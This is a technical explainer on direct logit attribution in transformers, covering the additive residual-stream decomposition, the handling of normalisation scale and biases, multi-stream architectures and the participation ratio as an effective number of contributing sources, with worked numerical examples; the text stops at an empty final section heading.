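# Splitting a Transformer's Logit into Contributions by Source, and Counting the Sources with the Participation Ratio

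## How the final residual stream is built as a sum

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and nearly every large language model is one. Given some text, it scores every candidate for the next piece of text and predicts the one with the highest score. Direct logit attribution splits such a score into signed shares, one for each part of the network, that add up to the whole score. The participation ratio condenses a list of shares into a single number, an effective number of parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, use such splits to find out which parts of a model a prediction depends on, and how many. The split is possible because the vector from which a transformer computes its scores is a sum, with one term added by each part of the network.

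### The parts of a transformer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still commonly study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The embedding replaces each token with a vector, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, the smallest version. GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position in the text, and "embedding" here means the sum of the two.

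From there on, the model keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention layers and MLP layers alternate. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head collects information from the current position and earlier ones, in proportions that depend on the text, and adds the result at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network or FFN) layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. By convention, a "12-layer" model has twelve attention layers and twelve MLP layers.

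After the last MLP, the final norm rescales the residual stream, a step the next section covers. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, then turns the rescaled vector into one number per token, called the token's logit. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by their sum.

A source is any part of the model that adds a vector to the residual stream, and the vector it adds is its write. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers pass information to each other only through it.

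### Unrolling the layers

Most current language models are pre-norm. Each layer computes its output from a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds that output to the original, so the stream itself is changed only by addition.

Let $x_0$ be the embedding at one token position, and let $a_l$ and $m_l$ be the writes of the attention layer and the MLP in layer $l$. Then

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + m_l .$$

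The attention layer computes $a_l$ from the normalised streams at this position and all earlier ones, and the MLP computes $m_l$ from the normalised value of $x_{l-1} + a_l$. Putting the expression for $x_1$ into the one for $x_2$ gives $x_2 = x_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2$, and carrying on to the last layer $L$ gives

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l .$$

For a 12-layer model, the sum has 25 terms (the embedding, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs), or 26 if you list the position vector separately. *Beyond Outliers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing models, writes the same sum with the attention term divided by head and multiplies it by the unembedding to get the logits, leaving out the final norm.

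The sum describes the residual stream at a single token position. When the model predicts the word after "The Colosseum is in the country of", that position is "of". Anything the model computed at "Colosseum" can affect this sum only through the attention writes, which carry information from one position to another. One attention write may therefore depend on many MLP writes at earlier positions, which the sum does not include as separate terms.

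Once a layer adds a term to the sum, the term stays there. The embedding also remains in the final sum, so it counts as a source just as each layer does. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and heads clear earlier information by reading it and adding its negative. The sum then keeps both terms even though they cancel, so the final vector can be much smaller than the terms that went into it.

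A researcher cannot recover the individual terms from the final residual stream alone, because many different sets of terms add up to the same vector. The researcher has to record the writes while the model runs.

### Why the sum is exact

Every write after the embedding is a nonlinear function of the writes before it, but the final residual stream still has an exact linear decomposition because the writes are added together. The nonlinear functions affect only how large each term is.

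Suppose the residual stream were a single number that starts at 2. Let the first layer add the square of what it receives, which is 4, so that the stream stands at 6. Let the second layer add 10 minus what it receives, or nothing if that is negative. It adds 4, and the stream ends at 10. The terms are 2, 4 and 4, and they sum to 10 exactly. They would do so for any functions whatever, because the decomposition is bookkeeping on values that the run has already produced. (In a real model it holds up to the rounding of computer arithmetic.)

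The sum accurately describes one run, but it can't be used to predict what would happen in another. In the example, if the stream starts at 3 instead of 2, the first layer adds 9, the second adds nothing, and the stream ends at 12 instead of 10. Raising the embedding by 1 therefore raises the result by 2. If we instead delete the first layer, the second receives 2 and adds 8, so the stream still ends at 10, even though the first layer's term was 4 in the original run.

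The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. This sum can't be expanded further into one term for every path from the input to the output, because the layers are nonlinear. An MLP's output for the sum of two vectors is not the sum of its outputs for each vector. *The Residual Expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed an expansion over paths. A commenter raised this objection, noting that the sum over components still holds, and the post's author accepted it. Elhage and colleagues do expand over whole paths, but only for small models without MLPs, where every step is linear if the norms are ignored and each head's attention proportions are taken as given.

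### Splitting the writes further

The list of twenty-five terms can be made much finer, because the last step inside both an attention layer and an MLP is multiplication by a matrix, and a matrix-vector product is itself a sum.

Take attention. Standard descriptions lay the heads' results $r^1, \dots, r^H$ end to end in one long vector and multiply it by an output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and obtain the same write as

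$$a = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h \, r^h .$$

So the heads are additive, and each has a write of its own. With 12 heads per layer, GPT-2 small has 144 of them.

A head's result is also a list of numbers, called the head's channels. Each head in this model has 64 channels, and each channel multiplies one column of the head's block. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses (head, channel) pairs as its unit for attention because each pair, like an MLP neuron, contributes a scalar times a fixed column of weights.

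The head's write also splits in another direction, by source token, meaning the token at the position from which the information came. At position $i$, the head's result is a weighted average of value vectors $v_j$, one from each position $j$ up to the current one:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j .$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ is the fraction of the head's attention at position $i$ that goes to position $j$, so the weights for each $i$ sum to one. Multiplying each $A_{ij} v_j$ by the head's output block gives one vector per source token.

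In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) gave a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model factual prompts such as the one about the Colosseum, and split each head's write between the tokens of the subject ("The Colosseum") and those of the relation ("is in the country of"). They found that some heads added two separate things at once. From the subject tokens, these heads promoted the right country along with other facts about the subject, and from the relation tokens they promoted countries in general. Splitting only by head would combine both contributions into a single term. Chughtai and colleagues caution that splitting by token may mislead in longer texts, since models move information around and may store it on intermediate tokens. Each term is labelled by its position, but late in the network the information at a position may have little to do with the word there.

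The MLP is simpler. If neuron $u$ has activation $s_u$, and $c_u$ is the column of the second matrix that belongs to it, the write is

$$m = \sum_u s_u c_u .$$

GPT-2 small has 3,072 MLP neurons per layer. Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which each activation is the product of two numbers, but a matrix still maps the activations to the output, so the output can be split by neuron in the same way. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts, and add a weighted sum of their outputs to the residual stream. The layer's contribution can therefore also be split by expert, a level between the whole layer and individual neurons.

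An MLP's output can be split exactly into contributions from its neurons, but no further. Each neuron's activation $s_u$ is a nonlinear function of its inputs, so there is no unique way to divide it among them.

The following counts are for a model with GPT-2 small's shape. The embedding counts as one term, and biases have no separate terms. The last row is for a prediction at position 2,048, the full context length of the model Oskin trained with this architecture.

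| Attention split into | MLP split into | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| layers | layers | 25 |
| heads | layers | 157 |
| heads | neurons | 37,009 |
| channels | neurons | 46,081 |
| heads and source tokens | neurons | 331,777 |

Oskin uses the 46,080 channels and neurons and excludes the embedding. The number of pieces grows quickly in larger models. McCormick (2025) writes the output as the sum of the embedding, weighted "messages" and weighted neurons, and puts the number of messages at about 8 million (32 layers × 32 heads × 8,192 source tokens) for Llama 3 8B on a text of 8,192 tokens. All of these lists have the same total but divide it into different numbers of pieces, which matters a good deal when the pieces are then counted.

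A bias is a constant vector that a layer adds regardless of its input, and GPT-2 has one at the output of every attention layer and every MLP. The 25-term list includes each of these biases in its layer's write. But they belong to no head or neuron, so a finer split must either give each layer a bias term or pool all 24 vectors into a single constant, which is the same for every text. A bias on the value vectors also adds only a constant, because the attention weights sum to one. Biases inside the MLP's nonlinear function need no term because the activations already include their effect. Elhage and colleagues leave biases out because one can fold them into the weights by adding a dimension that always equals one, and Oskin's own model has none.

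### Architectures where the identity changes

The derivation's only requirement is that every change to the residual stream between the embedding and the final norm is an addition. Some architectures don't meet this requirement.

In the original 2017 transformer, the norm comes after the addition, so each sublayer computes $x_l = \text{norm}(x_{l-1} + \text{write})$ and rescales everything accumulated so far. A twelve-layer model has 24 of these norms, two per layer. The embedding passes through all of them, and the last MLP's write passes through one. The final vector is still a sum if each norm's scale is held at its value from the run, but the terms are the writes as rescaled by later norms, so adding up the original writes no longer gives the final vector. GPT-2 moved the norm to the input of each sublayer, and most language models have kept it there.

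Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 use a milder variant, which normalises a layer's output just before adding it to the residual stream. The identity still holds if the layer's write is taken to be the normalised output. Splitting a write further by head or neuron requires taking each share through that norm as well.

Parallel layers leave the sum intact. GPT-NeoX and the Pythia models compute attention and MLP from the same input and add both:

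$$x_l = x_{l-1} + \text{Attn}(\text{norm}_1(x_{l-1})) + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}_2(x_{l-1})) .$$

In models that run attention and the MLP in parallel, the MLP doesn't read the output of the attention layer in the same block. This changes the values of the writes, but not their number or the way they add up. Oskin excludes these models from his tests because his measurements assume the sequential order. The identity itself doesn't depend on that order, and Chughtai and colleagues split heads by source token in a Pythia model, which uses the parallel arrangement.

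The largest departure is recent. *Hyper-Connections* (2024) introduced a design with several residual streams in place of one, and learnable connections between them. In the notation of DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the $n$ streams are the rows of a matrix $X_l$, and each layer $F_l$ updates them by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l \, F_l(A_l X_l) .$$

Here $A_l$ combines the streams into one input for the layer, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. An algorithm in *FLUID* (2026) for such a network copies the embedding into all $n$ streams at the start and sums the streams before the final norm.

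Because of $B_l$, the mixing matrices of all later layers multiply each write before it reaches the final residual stream, as Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *mHC* by unrolling the recursion. This can change the write's size drastically. In a 27-billion-parameter model with unconstrained mixing, training became unstable, and they measured peak amplification of about 3,000 from the product of these matrices, compared with 1 in an ordinary residual stream.

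Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections or mHC, forces every $B_l$ to be doubly stochastic: no negative entries, and every row and every column sums to one. Xie and colleagues chose the constraint for stability, but it also does something for the decomposition. If the columns of $B_l$ sum to one, mixing moves material between streams without changing their total. For a model that sums its streams at the end, the mixing matrices therefore drop out, and

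$$\text{sum of the final streams} = n\,x_0 + \sum_l g_l \, F_l(A_l X_l) ,$$

where $g_l$ is the sum of the entries of $C_l$. This is the old identity with one extra number per write. It is only approximate in practice, because the procedure in *DeepSeek-V4* alternates between normalising columns and rows, 20 times over, and finishes on the rows. And it fails for a model that combines its final streams with unequal weights, where the mixing matrices stay in the formula. The network also computes $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ afresh from the contents of the streams, so anyone who wants the split must record them along with the writes.

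Both models of the DeepSeek-V4 series use mHC, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion, and *cmHC* (2026) tests a variant on a mixture-of-experts model with 300 billion parameters. According to that paper, earlier work found that the learned mixing matrices in most layers stay close to the identity matrix, so the streams run nearly independently. *Depth Memory* (2026) groups hyper-connections with attention residuals, another recent design for mixing information across depth. With attention residuals, the plain sum also needs new weights.

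Little interpretability research has addressed models with several residual streams. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most existing techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. They trained and released an mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams, set pairs of streams to zero, and then restored one stream in each pair. For streams 0 and 1, restoring stream 0 undid 84 percent of the damage to the model's output on average, and restoring stream 1 undid 59 percent. The streams are evidently not interchangeable, and in such a model it may matter which stream a write went into as well as which layer it came from.

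### Where the idea comes from

Residual connections are older than the transformer, and Xie and colleagues derive the unrolled sum for residual networks in general. The sum has been used to interpret language models since 2020, when the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published the logit lens. The lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as though the model ended there, and shows which tokens would have scored highest. It therefore scores partial sums, each made up of the embedding plus all the writes up to that layer, with the full sum reached after the last layer.

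Elhage and colleagues set out the additive structure explicitly in December 2021, along with the splits by head and by source token. Researchers could then score individual terms as well as running totals. Chughtai and colleagues accordingly describe direct logit attribution as an extension of the logit lens from the whole residual stream to individual components.

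## How each source's contribution to a logit is computed

Direct logit attribution scores each write by applying the final norm and then the unembedding to it, as the model does to the whole residual stream. A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised stream with that token's row of the unembedding, meaning the sum of the products of their matching entries. The dot product of a sum of writes with the row equals the sum of each write's dot product with the row, so in a model with no final norm, each write's share of the logit would be its own dot product with the row. The final norm complicates this because it divides by a number that depends on all the writes together.

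### The formula

Many recent models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use RMSNorm. Let $x$ be the final residual stream at one position, with $d$ entries, and let $w_s$ be the write of source $s$, so that $x = \sum_s w_s$. RMSNorm first computes a single number, the scale, which is the root mean square of the entries:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2 + \varepsilon} .$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The norm then divides $x$ by $\rho$ and multiplies each entry by its own learned weight. These weights form a vector $\gamma$, called the gain. With $u_t$ for the unembedding row of token $t$, and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the logit is

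$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{(\gamma \odot x) \cdot u_t}{\rho} = \sum_s \frac{(\gamma \odot w_s) \cdot u_t}{\rho} .$$

The contribution of source $s$ to the logit of token $t$ is one term of the last sum:

$$c_s(t) = \frac{(\gamma \odot w_s) \cdot u_t}{\rho} = \frac{w_s \cdot (\gamma \odot u_t)}{\rho} .$$

The second form applies the gain to the unembedding row instead of the write, which gives the same result. Each token then has one fixed direction, $\gamma \odot u_t$, and a source's contribution depends on how far its write extends along that direction. The contribution is zero if the write is at right angles to the direction, regardless of the write's length, and negative if the write points the opposite way.

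The formula applies to a source of any size. For an MLP neuron with activation $s_u$ and output column $c_u$, the contribution is $(s_u/\rho)$ times $c_u \cdot (\gamma \odot u_t)$. The second factor depends only on the model's weights, so for a given neuron and token, only the activation $s_u$ and the scale $\rho$ vary with the text.

Contributions add up just as the writes to the residual stream do, so the contributions of an attention layer's heads and its output bias sum to the contribution of the whole layer.

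### A worked example

Suppose a two-layer model has a residual stream of four numbers and uses RMSNorm with every gain equal to 1. At some position, its five sources write the vectors in the table below, which sum to $(4, 2, 2, 1)$. The mean of the squares of these four entries is $25/4 = 6.25$, so the scale is $\sqrt{6.25} = 2.5$. The token with the highest logit has the unembedding row $(2, 1, 0, 0)$, and the token with the second-highest logit has $(1, 0, 2, 0)$.

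Attention 2 writes $(3, 0, 0, 0)$. Its dot product with the winner's row is 6, and dividing by 2.5 gives a contribution of 2.4 to the winner's logit. The other entries are computed the same way, and the last column is the contribution to the winner's logit minus the contribution to the rival's.

| Source | Write | To the winner's logit | To the rival's logit | To the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
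| Embedding | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Attention 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MLP 1 | (−1, 0, 1, 0) | −0.8 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Attention 2 | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| MLP 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sum | (4, 2, 2, 1) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The contributions sum to the same logits we get by normalising the whole residual stream first. For example, the winning token's logit is $(2 \times 4 + 1 \times 2)/2.5 = 4.0$. The two attention layers together contribute 3.2 of this, the MLPs together contribute 0.4, and the embedding contributes 0.4.

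### Why the scale stays at its actual value

The division by $\rho$ is the only step in the norm that isn't linear. The formula depends on using the same $\rho$ for every source, the value that the model computed on this text. Although the writes together determine this scale, it can't be split into parts that belong to single sources, because it also depends on products between different writes. In the example, the squared lengths of the five writes are 2, 2, 2, 9 and 2, which add up to 17, while the squared length of their sum is 25. The other 8 comes from those products. *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), from the open-source analysis library TransformerLens, gives the same reason in its code comments. The code reuses the recorded scale instead of normalising each write separately because the scale is global to the residual stream at each position.

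Normalising each write by its own root mean square gives contributions that don't sum to the logit. For the winner's logit, they become 1.4, 2.8, −2.8, 4.0 and 4.2, which total 9.7, but the logit is 4.0. This normalisation gives every write the same length, so it removes the information about which sources wrote a lot. MLP 2 now ranks above attention 2, although its true contribution is half as large.

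One could instead take the differences between successive logit lens readings. The logit lens normalises each partial sum by that sum's own scale. For the winner it gives 1.4 after the embedding, then 3.0, 0.8, 3.6 and finally 4.0. The differences add up to the right total, but the last one attributes only 0.4 to MLP 2, whose contribution is 1.2. MLP 2's write lengthens the stream, so the norm shrinks everything that earlier layers wrote, and the difference includes this shrinkage. Each difference therefore mixes what a layer wrote with its effect on earlier writes, and it depends on the order in which the writes arrive. Using the fixed scale avoids both problems.

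A source can also change the logits by changing the scale, as do the entropy neurons described in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, but the list of contributions leaves that effect out. In the example, Attention 1 writes 1 into the fourth entry, where both unembedding rows are zero, so this part of the write makes no contribution to either logit and affects them only by raising the scale a little.

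Because $\rho$ is the same positive number for every source at a position, leaving it out doesn't change the signs, ranking or relative sizes of their contributions. It is needed to compare contributions across texts, or to say how much of the actual logit a source supplied.

The gain can change the order of the contributions, because it multiplies each entry by its own factor. If the first gain in the example were 0.1, attention 2's product with the winner's row would drop from 6 to 0.6 and MLP 2's from 3 to 1.2, reversing their order. Papers sometimes leave out the whole norm. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the bare unembedding row to split each head's contribution to the top token's logit between the system prompt and a conflicting user instruction. The method picks the heads in which the user's text contributes more and rescales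 what those heads read from each source. Both contributions are at the same position, so leaving out the scale can't change which is larger, but leaving out the gain could. The method greatly raised compliance with the system prompt (from 6.8 to 83.5 percent in one test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model), so the approximation was evidently good enough for choosing heads, though not for an account in which the contributions must sum to the logit.

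### LayerNorm's mean subtraction, and the biases

GPT-2 and the Pythia models use LayerNorm, which does two things that RMSNorm does not. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries before dividing, and it adds a learned bias vector $\beta$ at the end:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the mean of the $d$ entries, which is subtracted from each entry, and the scale $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

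The subtraction causes no difficulty, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. In the example the five writes have means of 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.75 and 0.5. They add up to 2.25, the mean of $(4, 2, 2, 1)$. Subtracting from each write its own mean therefore has the same total effect as subtracting the stream's mean once, and the contribution becomes

$$c_s(t) = \frac{\big(\gamma \odot (w_s - \mu(w_s))\big) \cdot u_t}{\sigma} .$$

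Skipping the centring can give a contribution the wrong sign. In the example, the embedding's write has a dot product of 1 with the winner's row before centring. After centring, the write is $(-0.5, 0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$ and the dot product is −0.5, so in a LayerNorm model with these writes, the embedding would lower the winner's logit.

Centring removes the residual stream's component along one fixed direction, the vector whose entries are all equal. According to the comments in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026), centring every weight matrix that writes to the stream has the same effect. The writes then already have mean zero, and the LayerNorm formula takes the same form as the one for RMSNorm.

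The bias $\beta$ enters after the division, so no source wrote it and the scale does not touch it. It adds $\beta \cdot u_t$ to the logit of token $t$. Some models also have a bias in the unembedding itself, a number $b_t$ for each token. Together they make a constant that is different for each token but the same for every text, and the full identity is

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_s c_s(t) + \beta \cdot u_t + b_t .$$

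The constant should be listed separately, since assigning it to any layer would be arbitrary. The biases inside the attention and MLP layers belong to those layers' writes rather than to the constant. The final norm therefore divides them by the scale, so their contributions vary from text to text even though the bias vectors are fixed. Models with RMSNorm usually have neither $\beta$ nor $b_t$, so the contributions alone make up the logit.

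Researchers often fold the final norm into the unembedding before analysing a model. They multiply the norm's gain into the unembedding rows and move $\beta \cdot u_t$ into the unembedding's bias. The folded model computes exactly the same logits, but its final norm only centres and divides, so the writes can be measured against each token's unembedding row without first multiplying that row by the gain.

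### Three targets

The method can split any weighted sum of logits, not just a single raw logit, because a weighted sum of logits is also a dot product with one direction. It can't split a probability this way, because each source's effect on the probability depends on what the other sources contribute. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that overwrite a model's activations with ones from another run, that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

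Three targets are in common use.

The raw logit of the winning token is the simplest quantity to split, but it does not determine the token's probability on its own. Adding a constant $a$ to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax, and therefore their sum, by $e^a$, so the probabilities do not change. They depend only on the differences between logits.

The contributions can therefore change even when the predictions don't. In the example, subtracting 2 from the first entry of every token's unembedding row lowers every logit by $2 \times 4/2.5 = 3.2$, which leaves the predictions unchanged. But the winner's row is now $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, and the five contributions to its logit are 0.4, 0, 0, 0 and 0.4. Attention 2, previously the largest source with 2.4, now contributes 0. Each list correctly splits its model's raw logit, and the two models make the same predictions. So part of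 the raw logit comes from an arbitrary offset shared by all the unembedding rows.

The second target is the winner's logit minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Its contributions use $u_t - \bar u$ in place of $u_t$, where $\bar u$ is the average unembedding row. Adding the same vector to every row also adds it to $\bar u$, so $u_t - \bar u$ and the contributions don't change. Suppose the example's vocabulary had a third token, with row $(0, -1, 1, 0)$ and therefore a logit of 0. The average row would be $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and the average logit 2.4. The winner's centred logit would be 1.6, and the contributions to it would be 0, 0.4, −0.8, 1.2 and 0.8.

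TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documents a function that centres the unembedding in this way, so that sources which "just add something to every logit" mislead the analyst less. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, mean-zero logits are the library's default. A "raw" logit from a model loaded with the default settings is then already the second target. (This averages over tokens and has nothing to do with the centring inside LayerNorm, which averages over the entries of one vector.)

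The third target is the margin, the winning logit minus the logit of the strongest rival. Its contributions use $u_t - u_r$, where $r$ is the rival, and any shift common to all logits again cancels. The exponential of the margin is the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. In the example, $e^{0.8}$ is about 2.2, so the winner is 2.2 times as likely as its rival. Logit differences are natural logarithms of such ratios, so researchers quote them in nats, and a margin of 2 nats corresponds to a ratio of about 7.

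The margin also cancels contributions that raise both candidate tokens equally, which subtracting the vocabulary mean does not do. In a standard test sentence, John and Mary go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". Many parts of the model may promote names in general. They score highly on the second target because they raise "Mary" well above the average token, but they add nothing to the margin because they raise "John" just as much. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this margin, the logit difference, for this reason and trust it most when metrics disagree. They consider the bare logit somewhat unprincipled but usually serviceable.

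In the example, the embedding adds 0.4 to the winner's logit but 0.8 to the rival's, so its contribution to the margin is −0.4. Attention 2 adds 2.4 to the winner's logit and 1.2 to the rival's, so it contributes only 1.2 to the margin.

A source can change the margin through either token's logit or both, and its contribution to the margin doesn't show which. MLP 1's −1.2, for example, comes from lowering the winner's logit by 0.8 and raising the rival's by 0.4. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. The contributions also depend on which rival is chosen. A comparison with "John" can't explain why the model produced a name at all, because contributions that raise both names equally cancel. The developers of TransformerLens warn that choosing the tokens is important and difficult, and suggest also looking at a source's effect on all tokens.

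I think the margin is usually the right target for explaining why one token scored higher than another, and the centred logit is better when no single competing token stands out.

### Checking the sum

Researchers can use the identity to check any analysis. They run the model, record the writes and the final norm's scale, compute the contributions, and add the constant for the biases. The total should equal the logit the model produced, up to rounding error.

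Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested this decomposition on two models. Their prompts list sentences with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" and end with an unlabelled sentence. They decomposed the logit of the correct label minus that of the other label. Unlike a margin over the strongest rival, this difference is negative when the model gets the answer wrong. They multiplied the difference between the two labels' unembedding rows by the final normalization's gain, took the dot product of the result with the embedding and with the output of each attention head and MLP, and divided by the recorded normalization scale. The sum of these contributions differed from the model's own value by an average of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B.

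Rounding probably accounts for most of that. Gao and Gao ran the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. If the two logits lie in that range, rounding alone adds an average error of about 0.04 to their difference. That is noticeable when the average difference on their twelve-example prompts was 0.68 nats and no head in Qwen directly contributed more than 0.2. Running the model in 32-bit arithmetic lets the test detect much smaller discrepancies.

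TransformerLens has functions for each step.

| Function | What it computes |
|---|---|
| `decompose_resid` | the embeddings and the write of each attention and MLP layer |
| `stack_head_results` | the write of each head, with an optional remainder for everything else |
| `get_full_resid_decomposition` | the writes of all heads and neurons, the embeddings, and one row for the accumulated layer biases |
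| `apply_ln_to_stack` | the same writes, centred if the model uses LayerNorm, and divided by the recorded scale |
| `logit_attrs` | the contributions to a token's logit, or to a difference if the user also supplies `incorrect_tokens` |

For GPT-2 small, the first function returns 26 vectors and the third returns 37,011. The test catches several easy mistakes with these functions. `logit_attrs` divides the writes by the scale, so if `apply_ln_to_stack` has already processed them, they are divided twice. Neither function multiplies by the gain, so the totals are correct only for a model with the norm folded in. `logit_attrs` also leaves out the unembedding's bias, which includes $\beta \cdot u_t$ after folding, so in GPT-2 the user has to add that constant to the total to get the logit.

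Some mistakes pass the test. The optional remainder in `stack_head_results` is the final stream minus the sum of the heads, so a list that includes it always adds up, even if the head writes are wrong. A test on the margin cannot detect an error that shifts both logits equally, so it is worth testing the raw logit too, even if the analysis uses the margin. Gao and Gao treat the decomposition as an accounting identity. They run a separate test, replacing the outputs of heads, to check whether the model's answer depends on the sources they named.

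## The participation ratio as an effective number of sources

The participation ratio measures how many sources matter to a logit, whether the logit is split into 25 contributions or tens of thousands. Each source counts according to the size of its contribution, so the ratio needs no cutoff. Counting the nonzero contributions would include almost every source, and counting those above a cutoff would give an answer that depends on the cutoff.

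### Definition and range

Suppose that none of the $n$ contributions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ is negative and at least one is positive. (Real lists also contain negative contributions, and some of these results fail for them.) The participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2} .$$

In the two-layer example, the five contributions to the rival's logit were 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4. They sum to 3.2 and their squares sum to 2.56, so the participation ratio is $3.2^2/2.56 = 4$.

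Let $p_i = c_i / \sum_j c_j$ be the share of source $i$ in the total. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by the square of the total gives

$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} .$$

The sum of squared shares is an average share. If we cut the logit into many tiny equal pieces and draw one at random, it comes from source $i$ with probability $p_i$. That source's share is also $p_i$, so the average share over draws is $\sum_i p_i^2$. In the example this average is a quarter, the same as for four equal sources, so the effective number is 4 even though all five sources contributed.

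If $k$ sources contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, each of the $k$ shares is $1/k$. Their squares sum to $k \times 1/k^2 = 1/k$, so the participation ratio is $k$.

The smallest possible value of the participation ratio is 1. No share exceeds 1, so $p_i^2 \le p_i$ for every source, and therefore $\sum_i p_i^2 \le \sum_i p_i = 1$. The two sums are equal only if every share is 0 or 1, which means a single source contributes everything.

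The largest possible value is $n$. To see this, compare each share with $1/n$:

$$0 \le \sum_i \left(p_i - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 - \tfrac{2}{n} + \tfrac{1}{n} = \sum_i p_i^2 - \tfrac{1}{n} .$$

So the sum of squared shares is at least $1/n$, and it equals $1/n$ only if all $n$ shares are equal.

Multiplying every contribution by the same positive number multiplies the numerator and the denominator by that number squared, so the ratio doesn't change. The final norm's scale $\rho$ therefore cancels, though the norm's gain does not. Before the division by $\rho$, the five contributions in the example are 2, 1, 1, 3 and 1, and the ratio is again $8^2/16 = 4$.

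If the researcher averages the contributions over many texts before computing the participation ratio, the scale no longer cancels, and the result is a different quantity from the ratio on each text. Suppose one source supplies the whole logit on one text and another source supplies an equally large logit on a second text. The participation ratio is 1 on each text but 2 for the averaged contributions.

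### Spread and the largest share

The participation ratio depends only on the number of sources and on how unequal they are. Let $m$ be the mean of the contributions and $s$ their standard deviation, computed by dividing by $n$. Then $\sum_i c_i = nm$ and $\sum_i c_i^2 = n(m^2 + s^2)$, so

$$\text{PR} = \frac{n^2 m^2}{n(m^2 + s^2)} = \frac{n}{1 + \text{CV}^2}, \qquad \text{CV} = \frac{s}{m} .$$

CV is the coefficient of variation. In the example, the mean is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the CV is 0.5 and the formula gives $5/1.25 = 4$. The participation ratio is half the number of sources when the CV is 1, and a tenth of it when the CV is 3.

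This form also gives a baseline for judging a measured value. Random numbers also vary in size, so a participation ratio well below $n$ is not by itself a sign of structure. Numbers drawn from an exponential distribution have a CV of 1, so their participation ratio is about $n/2$. For the absolute values of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, it is about $0.64\,n$.

The participation ratio also sets limits on the largest share, $p_{\max}$. Replacing one factor of each $p_i^2$ by $p_{\max}$ can only increase the sum, so $\sum_i p_i^2 \le p_{\max} \sum_i p_i = p_{\max}$. The sum also includes $p_{\max}^2$ as one of its terms, so it is at least that large. Together these give

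$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}} \le p_{\max} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{PR}}} .$$

If the participation ratio is 4, the largest source supplies between 25 and 50 percent of the total. In the example it supplies 37.5 percent. If the ratio is 100, the largest source supplies between 1 and 10 percent. The largest share equals the lower limit exactly when all the nonzero contributions are equal. It comes close to the upper limit when one source is much larger than the others and a great many tiny ones supply the rest.

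Two very different lists of shares can have the same participation ratio. Shares of 35, 35 and 30 percent give a ratio of 2.99, and so do one share of 55 percent, three of 10 percent each and fifteen of 1 percent each, so it helps to report the largest share alongside the ratio.

### Where the formula comes from

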